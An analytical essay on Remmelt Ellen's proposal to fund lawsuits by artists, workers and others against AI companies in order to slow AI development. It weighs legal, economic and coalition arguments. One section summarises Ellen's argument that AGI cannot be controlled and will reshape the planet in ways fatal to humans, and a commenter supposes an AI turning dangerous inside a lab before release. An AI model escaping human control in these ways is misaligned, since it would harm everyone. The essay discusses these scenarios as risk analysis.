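# Remmelt Ellen's case for supporting lawsuits against AI companies to reduce extinction risk

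## What did Remmelt Ellen propose?

Remmelt Ellen, who helps run a training programme for AI safety researchers, has argued since 2023 that people who fear human extinction from AI should fund and support lawsuits against AI companies. The plaintiffs would be artists, writers, data workers, harmed users and environmental groups, who have their own grievances and need not share that fear. Ellen expects the lawsuits to slow scaling (building more capable AI with more data, computing power and money, and deploying it more widely).

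Ellen helped launch AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers to the field spend about three months on a research project in a small online team, and coordinates its projects on stopping or pausing AI. The camp had 251 participants over eight editions, according to Manifund's *10th edition of AI Safety Camp*, an appeal for donations from late 2023. Ellen also co-founded the Dutch organisation for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. Ellen has since left EA, objecting among other things to "technocratic projects with ruinous downside risks".

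The proposal came out of a debate that was then about six months old. People worried about extinction risk from AI had mostly worked on making advanced systems safe, and seldom on delaying them. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts objected to this in December 2022, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Grace reported that the usual answer to the idea of slowing AI down was "of course not", and thought the first guess should be "probably". Grace's list of ways to do it included persuading researchers to stop, limiting the trade in computing hardware and writing science fiction, but not lawsuits. Some who joined the debate doubted that outside groups would help, since those groups did not share the goal of preventing extinction. Ellen answered that several of them were already acting against the AI companies and were short of money.

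Those groups were mostly on the AI ethics side of a quarrel with the AI safety community. The safety community consists of researchers, funders and campaigners whose main concern is catastrophe or extinction from advanced AI. The ethics community cares chiefly about present harms, such as exploitation, discrimination and the use of people's data without consent. Ellen says ethics researchers resented how much money went into AI safety while its funders ignored people AI was already hurting. When the European Commission declared in 2023 that mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority, the safety side cheered and the ethics side objected. Ellen wanted safety funders to pay for lawsuits that the ethics side already favoured.

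### The Manifund application

Ellen first gave a budget for the idea in mid-2023, in an application on Manifund, a website where donors publicly choose which projects to fund. The application proposed a new organisation to help others file cases targeting the data that companies take to train their models, the harmful uses of those models, and the pollution from computing.

Ellen proposed starting with lawsuits over data. Ellen counted more than 25 organisations acting for people whose work or personal information AI companies had taken, and thought violations of copyright, privacy and employment contracts would be fairly easy to establish, especially in the EU. Suits over negligent design and misuse would come next. Liability is harder to establish in those cases, partly because a model's developer and the business that builds a product on it divide responsibility by contract. Ellen was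 looking for help from product safety engineers. Environmental suits would come last, because Ellen expected litigating organisations to need years before they turned to emissions from mines, chip factories and data centres.

Ellen wanted courts to issue injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something rather than pay money. Lawsuits often end without either kind of order, in a settlement, which is an agreement that closes the case before a final judgment, usually for payment.

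Over the previous six months, Ellen had already talked with leaders of the Concept Art Association, the European Guild for AI Regulation, the National Association of Voice Actors, the Authors Guild and the Distributed AI Research Institute, and had co-organised a Legal Actions Day in Brussels. Ellen reported two results from these meetings. The head of litigation at an organisation concerned with humanity's long-term future had "probably" decided to hire two legal experts for a month to compare ways of restricting data scraping in the EU, if a donor would pay. The Good Lobby, an advocacy group, was helping to look for lawyers who would give free initial advice on a European copyright case. Both results were tentative, and the copyright case would eventually need paid attorneys.

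The budget was a menu. The first $40,000 would cover six months of Ellen's own pay. With more money, a donor could choose among these:

- $40,000 for Tony Trupia, who was suing OpenAI without a lawyer
- $45,000 to prepare a class action by data workers against OpenAI
- $45,000 to prepare a European copyright case
- $48,000 for the two legal experts, at about $150 an hour for four weeks

The full budget came to $218,000. Ellen called this a "starter budget" and thought the field could absorb millions. If funding passed $85,000, Ellen planned to open a separate account for legal funds and recruit a panel of lawyers to advise on spending them. Ellen was also asking for a salary after losing one. AI Safety Camp had received grants that came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After FTX collapsed, the camp set money aside in case creditors claimed it back, and in June 2023 it froze a year of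 staff pay.

Ellen named one serious way the project could do harm. A badly prepared case might fail and set a bad precedent that would bind or guide later courts, or it might stop the same group of plaintiffs from suing the company again. The application gives little legal detail partly because of this risk, as Ellen did not want to warn the defendants.

Manifund's donors appear to have given the project nothing. Ellen's public account on the site lists dozens of donations up to 2026, all to three editions of AI Safety Camp. One user, Kerry Vaughan, offered $500 outside the platform to show support for Ellen's willingness to criticise a community that also funds such work. Ellen, a friend of Trupia's, later noted that Trupia's suit, one of the items on the menu, had gone ahead and then stalled. Ellen went back to AI Safety Camp, at first as a volunteer, and the work on restricting AI continued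 there on a smaller scale. In December 2024, *Funding Case* (Ellen, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024) still listed "neglected legal regulation" among the subjects the camp supported.

### Does the plan require that AI be uncontrollable?

Ellen believes that no method could keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe for good, which is a stronger view of the danger than most people in AI safety hold. Ellen's *The Control Problem* (2023) sets out an argument that Ellen credits to the systems theorist Forrest Landry. Ellen defines AGI as machinery that learns, and that runs, repairs and reproduces its own parts without needing people any longer. To control such machinery, a system would have to sense what the machinery is doing, model the surroundings, simulate the consequences, compare them with what humans need, and correct the difference. Ellen argues that this loop can catch only a tiny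 share of the machinery's effects on the world.

Ellen argues that selection will then make components more common if their side effects happen to help them persist and multiply, whatever goals the designers put in. Chips and factories tolerate, and sometimes need, extreme temperatures, toxic chemicals and very little water or oxygen. Ellen concludes that, over enough time, the machinery will remake the planet to suit its own parts, creating conditions in which humans cannot live. Ellen calls this process substrate-needs convergence, and it doesn't require any machine to intend to kill people.

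One commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, accepted that the pressure might be real but denied that it made safety impossible. The commenter argued that engineers could try to build in the restraint that evolution gave human children, and that whole societies have maintained restraint that requires sacrifice for generations, as India's Hindu majority has by refusing to eat cattle. Ellen replied that such analogies fail because AGI, unlike a child, would not depend on humans. That is a reason to expect strong pressure, but it does not show that no design could withstand it, and Ellen's post contains no formal derivation that would. The commenter concluded that these arguments show practical difficulty but not logical impossibility, which seems right.

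Ellen answered that practical unsolvability "would also be enough justification" for restricting AI companies now, but has kept the stronger view. In *Designing for perpetual control* (2025), Ellen argued that the longer engineers must guarantee safety, the more their task resembles controlling a machine forever.

Ellen wrote in the Manifund application that, for the purpose of the grant, it does not matter whether control is impossible or merely very hard. Researchers who had worked on it for a decade or more had made little progress, while the companies had scaled quickly. Slower scaling would give researchers time to find a method or learn that none exists.

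This argument supports starting lawsuits, because a donor who thinks the problem can be solved in thirty years and a donor who thinks it can't be solved at all could fund the same one. They would disagree later, since the first donor needs a delay and the second needs a permanent stop. A plan that slows AI companies for a few years gives the second donor very little unless something more lasting follows.

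### The September 2023 post

On 22 September 2023, Ellen took the idea to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, in a post titled *We are not alone*. The forum was holding an AI Pause Debate Week. Most proposals for a pause needed new laws or treaties, but Ellen's needed only lawsuits under existing laws. Ellen believed that by scraping the web, companies were breaking laws on copyright, personal data, and the spread of child abuse images.

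The post was an abridged plan for a funder that omitted the project details and was narrower than the application. It began with "creatives", Ellen's word for artists, writers, voice actors and others whose work companies use to train AI models. They had suffered "data laundering", in which companies take copyrighted or personal material from the web and turn it into a commercial model without consent. If a first case showed that legal action was feasible, it would become a template. Later cases could then use employment and whistleblower law to help underpaid or misled workers; product safety, false advertising and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) to help people harmed by AI products; and environmental rules to deal with the computing.

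Ellen wanted to start in Europe. Nobody had yet sued in the EU, and Ellen judged the case there to be stronger than in the United States, where creatives had already filed six class actions. The companies' main defence in the US is fair use, which permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors, the last of which is the effect on the market for the original work (Clifford Chance, *AI and copyright*, 2026). Ellen cited a prediction market that gave a 24% chance that US copyright law would make it illegal by 2027 to train image generators on scraped art.

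That judgement rested on a reading of EU law that Ellen stated too flatly. The EU has two exceptions for text and data mining, which permit automated copying for analysis under stated conditions. One covers scientific research, and the other is general but lets copyright holders opt out. Ellen wrote that commercial mining for AI was illegal because a 2001 directive forbids any use of an exception that prejudices the rightsholder's legitimate interests or conflicts with normal exploitation of the work. But Ellen had quoted the directive's preamble. The binding article forbids prejudice to those interests only when it is unreasonable, which gives a judge more discretion.

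Ellen's doubt about the exceptions was still reasonable. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, citing that same article, has questioned whether rules that predate generative AI can apply to it. But in December 2025, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*, the Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected the photographer Robert Kneschke's claim against LAION, a non-profit that assembles image datasets, and held that both exceptions cover training AI models. A further appeal was pending in 2026. Ellen presented the European route to potential funders as legally settled in 2023, when it was still an open question.

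### From lawsuits to a market crash

For the next year and a half Ellen mostly kept track of other people's cases. In March 2024 Ellen posted a list of US lawsuits against OpenAI, which grew to fifteen. Ten were copyright suits by programmers, authors, a YouTuber and news publishers. Two were about privacy and one was for libel. In the remaining two, Elon Musk and Trupia accused the company of betraying its founding mission. Ellen predicted many more suits over workers' rights, product liability and the environment, the later stages of the template, but the list included none of these. On 26 March 2025 Ellen shared a map of 40 US copyright suits against AI companies, made by a website that tracks them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024), which the site keeps updating, had reached 80 suits by February 2026.

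By the time of the map, lawsuits had become one tactic among several for Ellen. In October 2024 Ellen was an organiser with Stop AI, a nonviolent protest group, and explained in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) why its members would sit down at OpenAI's entrance gate on the 21st. On that day Ellen published *OpenAI defected, but we can take honest actions* (2024), whose title refers to OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins. *OpenAI defected* recommended actions that included speaking out in public, demonstrating the models' faults, informing politicians, donating to groups that represent affected communities, and filing a lawsuit or complaining to regulators and state attorneys general.

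In the same post, Ellen gave lawsuits a different purpose. In 2023, Ellen had wanted injunctions to stop particular practices. Now Ellen stressed that OpenAI was on course to lose $5 billion that year and needed new investment at least every ten months. Ellen argued that communities could help make OpenAI fail by holding it liable for harm, and that the failure of the industry's leader might scare investors away from the other companies.

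Ten days earlier, Ellen had argued that a crash in the AI market was the best chance of restricting AI. After a crash, executives would be distracted and short of political influence, and a coalition of environmentalists, creatives, workers and safety campaigners could get laws on scraping, labour, product liability and computing passed and enforced. The allies and most of the laws were the same as in 2023. But in 2023 Ellen had wanted to use legal pressure to weaken the companies, and now the plan was to apply it once a crash had weakened them. Ellen also said this chance would be lost if companies began earning billions from large models in the next few years, which would lock the world into a path towards extinction.

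Ellen's confidence that the AI market would crash wavered after the US election of November 2024, because of the incoming administration's ties to technology investors, and then recovered. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), Ellen wrote that the bubble would most likely burst by 2027 and called preparing for this "our best bet". Ellen judged that the inside game, influencing AI companies through cooperation and access, was already failing. The outside game of protest, law and public opinion would need people the safety community lacked, so Ellen urged funders to pay for a movement outside that community. In May 2025, Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch announced a bet on whether the crash would come. None of Ellen's EA Forum posts between then and March 2026 mentions a lawsuit in its title.

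## How could lawsuits slow AI development, and where might that fail?

Ellen's purpose for the lawsuits changed between 2023 and 2025, but both versions assume that court cases can slow AI companies down. Ellen never set the argument out in steps. It comes to roughly this:

1. Making advanced AI safe, or learning that nobody can, will take longer than the companies' present pace allows.
2. Companies can scale only with data, labour, computing power and the freedom to put their models to many uses.
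3. Existing laws already restrict how companies obtain or use each of these.
4. Courts can enforce those laws by imposing costs and injunctions, without new legislation or a treaty.
5. Many people with good claims cannot afford to bring them.

So donors who pay for the lawsuits buy time for safety research.

Most of Ellen's readers already agreed that safety research needs time, but a delay helps only if nobody else takes the lead meanwhile. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of AI practitioners and the public, notes that a duty to get permission for all training data could favour companies in countries with looser copyright law. If a lawsuit holds one company back for a year while a rival catches up, safety researchers gain much less than a year.

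The point about scaling holds only if companies can't easily replace the inputs they lose, for example by buying another dataset. The legal point holds only if companies have broken the law, which is in dispute for copyright. One forum commenter thought many plaintiffs had plenty of money. Ellen replied that the artists, writers and data workers who had been in touch needed help even to pay for legal advice. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, can pay its own lawyers, so donations would matter most to plaintiffs like Ellen's contacts.

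### Four ways a lawsuit could cause delay

An injunction is the most direct way a lawsuit could slow AI development. A judge could forbid a company to train on certain works or order it to withdraw a model, and the company would have to retrain, buy licences or stop. Damages work less directly, and only if they are large. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) note in *The Common Pile v0.1* that the copyright suits could cost developers billions of dollars, but a company that raises billions every year may treat that as a business expense. Legal fees and the time managers and engineers spend on a case are a smaller burden still. A lawsuit may also deter investors long before a verdict.

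An earlier proposal on the EA Forum relied mainly on deterrence. It called for a charity to give legal help to people harmed by AI, much as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, does in internet freedom cases. A few landmark cases would scare off investors and new competitors, turn public opinion against AI companies and start policy debates. One supporter added that donors need only pay for the first cases, since lawyers seeking large payouts would copy whatever worked.

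Another commenter doubted that this would be worth the money, because finding and pursuing a good case would probably cost millions of dollars and the company would then settle quietly. Settlements often include confidentiality clauses, which would hide the result from the investors it was meant to frighten. If a case did reach judgment, the court would almost certainly award money and not an injunction. A commenter named Jason pointed out that users may have signed agreements limiting their right to sue.

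Settlements are a serious problem for the plan, because most of the delay would have to come from injunctions or frightened investors, and a settlement removes both. It replaces an uncertain liability with a known cost, which could even make a company easier to invest in. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which thinks the developers have the better legal argument, suspects that the copyright suits are mostly "an elaborate scramble for leverage" in settlement talks.

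### Why not regulation or a global pause?

Ellen preferred lawsuits to risk-based regulation, which requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of their products. Ellen argued that companies help to shape such rules, whereas in court "the most AI companies can do is try not to lose". OpenAI, for example, had lobbied against the EU classing its GPT models as "high risk". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment, let its own staff and board judge whether a model was safe enough for scaling to continue.

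To support this, the September 2023 post quoted *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), a law paper by Margot Kaminski of the University of Colorado. Kaminski argues that American and European lawmakers have converged on a light form of risk regulation that usually assumes companies will deploy the technology. This regulation works best on harms that regulators can count, and it can make political choices look technical. It rarely compensates the injured. It also lacks the feedback that liability cases give regulators about what is going wrong, and attempts to make the rules more adaptable can let industry capture them.

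That supports Ellen's complaint about regulation, but Kaminski doesn't conclude that lawsuits should replace it. Kaminski writes that risk regulation may in many ways be "a good-enough fit" for AI, and that American tort law will miss many of AI's harms, because causes are hard to trace and the injuries are often small, cumulative or not physical. The strictest controls in the passages Ellen quoted come from regulators, who license medicines and nuclear reactors under legislation.

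Kaminski also cites a 2021 ruling in which the US Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone was not enough of an injury to sue over. A lawsuit over extinction could only be about a risk of future harm, so it would have little chance. This is a good reason for Ellen to look to artists and workers, who have injuries that a court can recognise.

Ellen underestimated what companies can do once someone sues them. They can settle, buy licences, appeal, or ask legislators to change the law. They can also win and set the kind of bad precedent that Ellen had warned of in the Manifund application. One commenter cited Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, whose failed suits against technology companies had, in the commenter's view, weakened the agency. Ellen agreed, calling this a "strong point". Artists suing over the image generator Stable Diffusion had already made technical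 mistakes in their complaint, so Ellen wanted to prepare the European case rigorously rather than file fast. But careful preparation uses up time that the lawsuits are supposed to gain.

The same commenter said that regulation could hardly make matters worse, since almost nothing restricted scaling at the time. Ellen answered that the companies expected regulation, so any rules should be compared with the restrictions that governments would otherwise have passed. Weak rules that look legitimate could replace strong ones, but that possibility supports writing better rules as much as it supports lawsuits.

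Another commenter wanted the money to go towards an indefinite global pause on frontier AI. The commenter hoped the existing lawsuits would succeed but thought courts were far too slow, and expected OpenAI to drag out the appeals until it was too late. They offered to contribute to any case likely to finish within 6 to 12 months. Ellen replied that treaties are slower than lawsuits. Governments took from 1946 to 1968 to reach the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, even though the public had seen what the bombs could do. A lawsuit, by contrast, involves only a few parties and follows an established procedure, and many can run at once. The commenter answered that individual governments could limit data and computing power first and negotiate treaties afterwards. Ellen saw no political will for that.

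Ellen is right that a plaintiff can file a lawsuit this month, whereas nobody can sign a treaty that soon, but courts may still be too slow. American judges can grant a preliminary injunction before trial, but generally only to a plaintiff who will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. Without an injunction, a lawsuit's early effect comes from legal costs and nervous investors. A judgment also binds only the defendant, whereas a moratorium would bind every company in the countries that adopted it.

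### The coal plant comparison

Several commenters objected that the plaintiffs' aims had nothing to do with extinction. One commenter answered with an analogy. An environmental group wants to stop a new coal plant because of its carbon emissions, while locals are suing because the plant lacks proper planning permission and will spoil their view. Moving the plant elsewhere would satisfy the locals but not the environmentalists. The commenter thought the environmentalists would still be "insane" not to help, because the dispute costs the developer money and takes up its time, new sites are hard to find, and the developer might well give up.

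Ellen's example was the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that "sued coal plant after coal plant, on whatever violations they could find", and so, Ellen wrote, prevented coal from expanding under President Trump. The expansion it stopped was an earlier one. According to Grunwald, in *Can the war on coal still be won?*, the campaign began in the early 2000s, after a White House task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney called for 200 new coal plants. The club's lawyers and volunteers fought the plants and stopped almost all of them. The Sierra Club's *The Coal Industry is Bankrupt* puts the number at 184. The club then turned to closing old plants through a campaign called Beyond Coal, which the billionaire Michael Bloomberg helped to fund. Utilities have retired or promised to retire 390 plants, which leaves about 140.

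The economy also helped the campaigners. After the 2008 financial crisis, utilities expected electricity demand to grow more slowly and struggled to justify new plants of any kind. One of the cancelled projects, the White Stallion plant in Texas, closely resembles the commenter's analogy. Local residents, landowners and businesses joined environmental groups to oppose it. But the developers also had trouble finding water and money, and the environmentalists partly credited cheap natural gas, according to Courthouse News' *Enviros Applaud Surge in Folding Coal Plant Plans*.

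Analysts disagree about how much the campaign did to close existing plants. Storrow (2019), in *How much credit can Beyond Coal claim for plant closures?*, quotes a coal consultant who thought its impact "paled compared to cold, hard economics", chiefly cheap gas. Drake and York (2021), in *Kicking Ash*, tested such claims with a statistical model of when American coal units retired between 2008 and 2016. They found no evidence that the level of gas prices had sped up closures. The campaign shortened the life of each unit it targeted by an average of 24.4 months, more than any other factor they measured, but federal regulation reached more units and had the largest effect overall. Drake and York also estimate that other coal plants replaced 40% of the electricity the retired units had generated.

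These findings are encouraging about campaigning but less so about lawsuits as a substitute for regulation. Two years is also a small part of a coal unit's life, which is normally 50 to 60 years according to The Conversation, though it would be a long delay for the leading AI companies. The shift to other coal plants has a parallel in AI, where the customers of a company that loses in court can go to its competitors.

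Besides suing over violations, the campaign did much of its work at state utility commissions, which decide what electricity companies may charge. In Oklahoma in 2015, a Sierra Club lawyer got an executive to admit under oath that the coal his company imported cost more than local wind power. The commission rejected the company's plan to upgrade its coal plant, then reversed itself under political pressure. The club won at the state supreme court in 2018, but the company went ahead with the upgrade and the commission eventually let it charge customers for the work.

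A binding order can be more effective. In 2009 Duke Energy accepted a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement that required it to close or refuel two units at its Gallagher plant in Indiana. Cho, Baker and Manner (2025) found in *Enforcing Clean Air, Achieving Climate Benefits* that the state's carbon emissions fell sharply and stayed lower. A similar order against an AI company would be close to what Ellen wanted in 2023.

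But AI companies are harder targets than coal utilities were. No commission has to approve their prices, and they can train a model in another state or country. Coal was also becoming uncompetitive when the campaign attacked it, while demand for AI is growing so fast that it is keeping coal plants open. DeSmog (2025) counted at least 15 American coal plants whose owners postponed closing them that year, mostly because data centres were expected to need more electricity. Canary Media reports that the federal government has ordered others to stay open against the plans of state regulators and utilities. A government that wants AI to grow could similarly override courtroom victories by changing the law.

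The biggest difference from the Sierra Club's coal lawsuits is that an AI company can replace scraped books with licensed ones and still build the same dangerous model. Replacing a coal plant with a wind farm eliminates the plant's carbon emissions, which is what the Sierra Club wanted.

### Would winning make AI any safer?

One commenter raised this point about the later stages of Ellen's template, arguing that an AI that runs on nuclear or geothermal power is no less dangerous than one that runs on coal. The commenter added that employment law would not affect OpenAI and Meta much because they paid their staff well. Ellen agreed about nuclear power but said that environmentalists also object to the mining, chemicals and water that the hardware requires. On wages, Ellen replied that the companies underpay many outsourced data workers. Both replies add grounds for suing, but neither connects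 those grounds to the danger. An environmental suit slows AI only while clean power or new sites remain scarce, and a wage claim slows it only if higher pay is a serious expense.

The commenter also thought that liability would come too late if an AI became dangerous suddenly, especially inside a company's laboratory before release. Ellen didn't find this plausible, because a model has to work amid the much greater complexity of the world outside. But many AI safety researchers take the scenario seriously, and for them it is a strong objection to suits over harmful products, since no court could award damages after an extinction. Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms they cause, and that this is part of a strong case for regulation. Suits over data are less vulnerable to the objection about timing, because the alleged violation happens before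 or during training and plaintiffs don't have to wait for a disaster.

One commenter on the legal assistance proposal wanted the charity to choose legal arguments that would push companies towards steps that might reduce extinction risk, not just the arguments most likely to win a payout. Another agreed, and warned that companies respond to the fear of damages, so they will come to treat "safety" as whatever reduces their largest legal exposure. A company that keeps losing libel cases, for example, will train its models not to defame people, which does nothing to keep the models under control.

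This advice conflicts with Ellen's plan to begin with copyright and privacy suits, since a company can comply with both kinds of law without being more careful about dangerous capabilities. Suits over negligent testing or design would reward caution directly, but Ellen had left those for later.

Even if artists won completely, the danger might remain, because the companies could pay them. The commenter who favoured a global pause raised this objection and suggested most people would be happy with royalties, or with a universal basic income plus a share of the profits. Ellen thought such an income politically unrealistic and said that creatives "don't just want to be paid money". They also want companies to ask for consent before training on their work, and those Ellen talked with didn't want large models that regurgitate it.

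If courts required consent for every work, AI development could slow drastically. *The German Commons* (2025), which presents a collection of openly licensed German text, calls it infeasible to get consent from authors and copyright holders across the whole web. But a lawsuit may not end with what the plaintiffs first wanted. Some will accept money, and one artist who holds out has almost no effect on a company that can train on everyone else's work.

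### Could companies do without the data?

The commenter's analogy relied on new sites being hard to find, so how well it applies to AI depends on how hard it is to find other data. In the 2023 thread, someone asked Ellen about a Microsoft paper on phi-1.5, a small model trained largely on textbook-style text written by another AI model. Ellen thought the method could produce a pretty good chatbot, but doubted it could match ChatGPT's range without examples of news and social situations. Researchers have since tested several substitutes.

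Leaving out the websites that object seems to barely affect a model's performance. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed from a large web dataset every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), one on the full dataset and one on the reduced dataset. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first averaged 42.5 and the second 42.8. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well made almost no difference, partly because other sites republish the news. The reduced data did hurt performance in medicine. These were small models, but the result suggests that a ruling that only made companies respect opt-outs would barely slow them.

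A ban on all unlicensed text would be much more serious. Kandpal and colleagues collected eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, and trained two models of 7 billion parameters on it. The models performed about as well as older ones, such as Llama 2, that were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation. But Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), did better on most tests. The open models were trained on 1 and 2 trillion tokens, and the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion. Open text is therefore enough for a decent small model, but far too little to train models the way leading companies do.

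Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write, can add to the supply of training data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports on more than 1,000 training runs. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text let models reach the same performance five to ten times faster than ordinary text alone. Rephrased text on its own was no faster, and mixtures with AI-generated textbooks showed signs of "model collapse", in which models get worse from training on other models' output. So the method that works best still starts from web pages that other people wrote. Kandpal and colleagues left out AI-written text because it is unsettled whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed work can be openly licensed.

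So Ellen was right that companies would struggle to replace the web if courts barred them from using nearly all of it. If courts barred less, companies could buy the data they need most. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs* argues that getting permission for millions of works is daunting for the richest AI companies and impossible for smaller ones. A duty to license could therefore drive out smaller competitors and leave only the companies closest to building the AI that Ellen fears.

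## Would the alliance cost the safety movement more than it gains?

Ellen thought that paying for lawsuits would do some good even if no court ever ruled, because it would win the safety community allies. In the comments on the September 2023 post, Ellen wrote that giving creatives unconditional funding would somewhat ease the conflict with the AI ethics community. Ellen didn't expect the two communities to like each other, only to stop hampering each other's work. Ellen was more hopeful in the Manifund application, predicting that legal funding would even heal divisions within AI safety, where some people were upset at how much the community had supported AI companies.

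An essay on the EA Forum had already called for a broader alliance soon after GPT-4 came out. It traced both present harms and extinction risk to a few companies' power to make decisions affecting everyone without oversight. The two communities could therefore work together to slow the companies down while still disagreeing about whether AI was too stupid or too clever. The essay listed copyright suits among the possible tools and said that much smaller coalitions had held back solar geoengineering for at least a decade. One commenter worried that members of a coalition would stop making arguments their allies found weird. Another accepted that drawback but pointed out that allies also know things the safety community doesn't.

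The essay is convincing about who the opponent is but less so about what the allies want. A company that licensed its data, paid its workers properly and answered to a regulator might satisfy many ethics researchers but could still build an AI that nobody can control.

A reader who mostly agreed with Ellen had become more pessimistic about the feud over the past year and doubted that a one-sided gesture by the safety community would end it. Ellen replied that funding creatives was no sacrifice, since restricting data laundering would help the safety community too. That is a good reason to spend the money, but it makes the gesture less generous. Ellen described ethics researchers as "very sharp at noticing power imbalances", so they would probably notice that the donors were paying for something they wanted anyway. The money never came, so nobody knows how the researchers would have responded.

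### Relations with AI companies

One commenter was happy with protests and with lobbying for a moratorium, but opposed the lawsuits. They thought "nuisance lawsuits" would turn sympathetic insiders at AI companies against the safety community and convince them that it was acting in bad faith. The commenter would have accepted this if the lawsuits could prevent extinction, but expected the lawsuits to be only a minor nuisance.

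There may have been many such insiders, since Ellen estimated in the same thread that at least half of OpenAI's machine learning researchers were worried about extinction risk. The word "nuisance" is unfair to an illustrator who sues because a company copied her work, though it is a fairer description of the Sierra Club strategy Ellen admired, which was to sue over whatever violations the group could find.

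Ellen replied that years of goodwill had helped the companies to scale and had given the safety community no leverage over them. Ellen wrote that animal welfare groups expose what companies are doing wrong, draft binding commitments for them and increase public pressure until their leaders find it sensible to change. The safety community, in Ellen's view, was too afraid of losing access to do anything similar. On Manifund, a user named J C asked what leverage the community had ever had. J C thought it had gained some by cooperating, through trust, chances to present its arguments in depth, and direct decision-making power. Ellen answered that the companies had depended much more on the community's money, recruits and ideas when they were start-ups.

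Events since then give some support to both. Anthropic has publicly supported making it possible to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work, which suggests that safety arguments reach company leaders. But PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a global pause, has protested against Google DeepMind for breaking voluntary commitments it made at an AI summit in Seoul. Ellen predicted that companies would pay "lip service" to extinction risk and carry on scaling, and Anthropic's statement doesn't refute that.

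Ellen and the commenter ended up both wanting to combine the inside game with the outside game. The commenter agreed that the old approach had focused too much on the inside game, but thought it had made sense while effective altruism was small and the public seemed unlikely to care. They left open whether the same people could play both. An organisation that pays for a lawsuit against OpenAI can't expect OpenAI to confide in it. In the Manifund application, Ellen proposed setting up a new organisation so that researchers who work with the companies could keep their distance from it. This would help only if company staff saw the researchers and the new organisation as separate, which is harder in a small community where many groups share the same donors.

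### Would artists' policies make AI less safe?

The fullest argument against this kind of alliance, *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (Barnett, 2022), predates Ellen's proposal. Matthew Barnett wrote it in December 2022, when digital artists had just staged a mass protest against AI art on the website ArtStation and some were planning to hire a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright law. Some of his friends thought the safety community should side with the artists to slow AI down. Barnett disagreed. He didn't mind people in the safety community telling the artists that they too wanted to delay AI, for different reasons, but he worried that they would help pass the artists' policies on the grounds that any delay was better than nothing.

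Barnett argued that AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and that blocking one of these would not stop progress in the others. Governments' choice of which to restrict will affect the kind of AI that companies build, and some kinds are easier than others to align, or make do what people intend. A law written to protect artists' incomes would restrict the right one only by coincidence.

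Barnett thought that if the US Congress allowed companies to train only on very permissively licensed data, such as public domain works, the resulting AI might resemble a person from over 95 years ago. Safety researchers might also no longer be able to get the data they needed. If the restrictions later ended, progress could come in a sudden, dangerous jump. Bad rules are also hard to replace. Barnett preferred to wait and ask openly for laws against extinction risk, since "human extinction is actually quite a natural thing to care about".

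One commenter argued that limits on data would also make language models reflect fewer people's values, because models learn human values mainly by imitating what people write and would be trained on fewer people's writing.

Others replied that few artists wanted what Barnett feared. One cited a popular video by an artist who wanted companies to ask permission or pay, as they already tended to do with music. Another expected the artists to campaign for four things:

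- no copyright protection for AI-generated images
- training only on work whose owners have opted in
- labels on AI-generated content
- less promotion of that content on social media

This commenter thought labels would be slightly good for safety and was undecided about the rest. They also doubted that copyright law would deprive safety researchers of much, because the data most useful for safety research, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, was mostly not public. Barnett's scenario of old-fashioned AI also looks unlikely now that Kandpal and colleagues have trained decent small models on openly licensed text.

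Barnett's worry about bad rules becoming permanent applies more to lobbying than to Ellen's lawsuits, which would enforce laws that already exist. The worry about restricting the wrong thing applies to both. Unless donors attach conditions to their money, the plaintiffs decide what to ask the court for and when to settle. Donors who use conditions to steer a case towards an outcome that makes AI safer lose much of the goodwill that Ellen hoped to earn.

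In *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*, Ellen proposes long-term bans on machines that learn more than one job and on hardware that can process more data than a narrow use requires. Either ban would prevent general-purpose AI, but an artist couldn't win one in a copyright case. If Barnett is right about the data, Ellen has less to lose than most donors, because Ellen believes alignment research can't succeed. A donor who thinks it can succeed should count any harm to that research against the lawsuits.

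Barnett made an exception for people who expected very powerful AI within five years. For them, helping "vaguely friendly groups" pass badly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible", because there might be no later chance to regulate. Those five years end in December 2027. Someone who now expects such AI within a year or two has little reason to wait for a better law.

Barnett also said the alliance might be "mildly dishonest", without explaining why. Presumably the dishonesty would lie in supporting a cause while hiding your reasons. But the application and the post both say that the lawsuits are meant to slow AI down, and Ellen objects to the present harms as well. Donors who care only about extinction could tell the plaintiffs so. This would also be prudent, since a company that discovered a secret funder could use that to discredit the case.

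Another objection is that large copyright owners would benefit most. One commenter on the EA Forum was "extremely skeptical" of allying with copyright lobbyists, because almost nobody thinks that art generators could cause extinction. Big AI companies were already negotiating deals with the largest rights holders, and Adobe and Disney were developing their own AI. EleutherAI, an independent research group with ties to effective altruism, depended heavily on open datasets. Ellen was working with guilds and associations of individual artists, not with Disney. But Disney could also use a precedent that an illustrator wins, and it has far more work to license.

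### Do people with other motives make useful allies?

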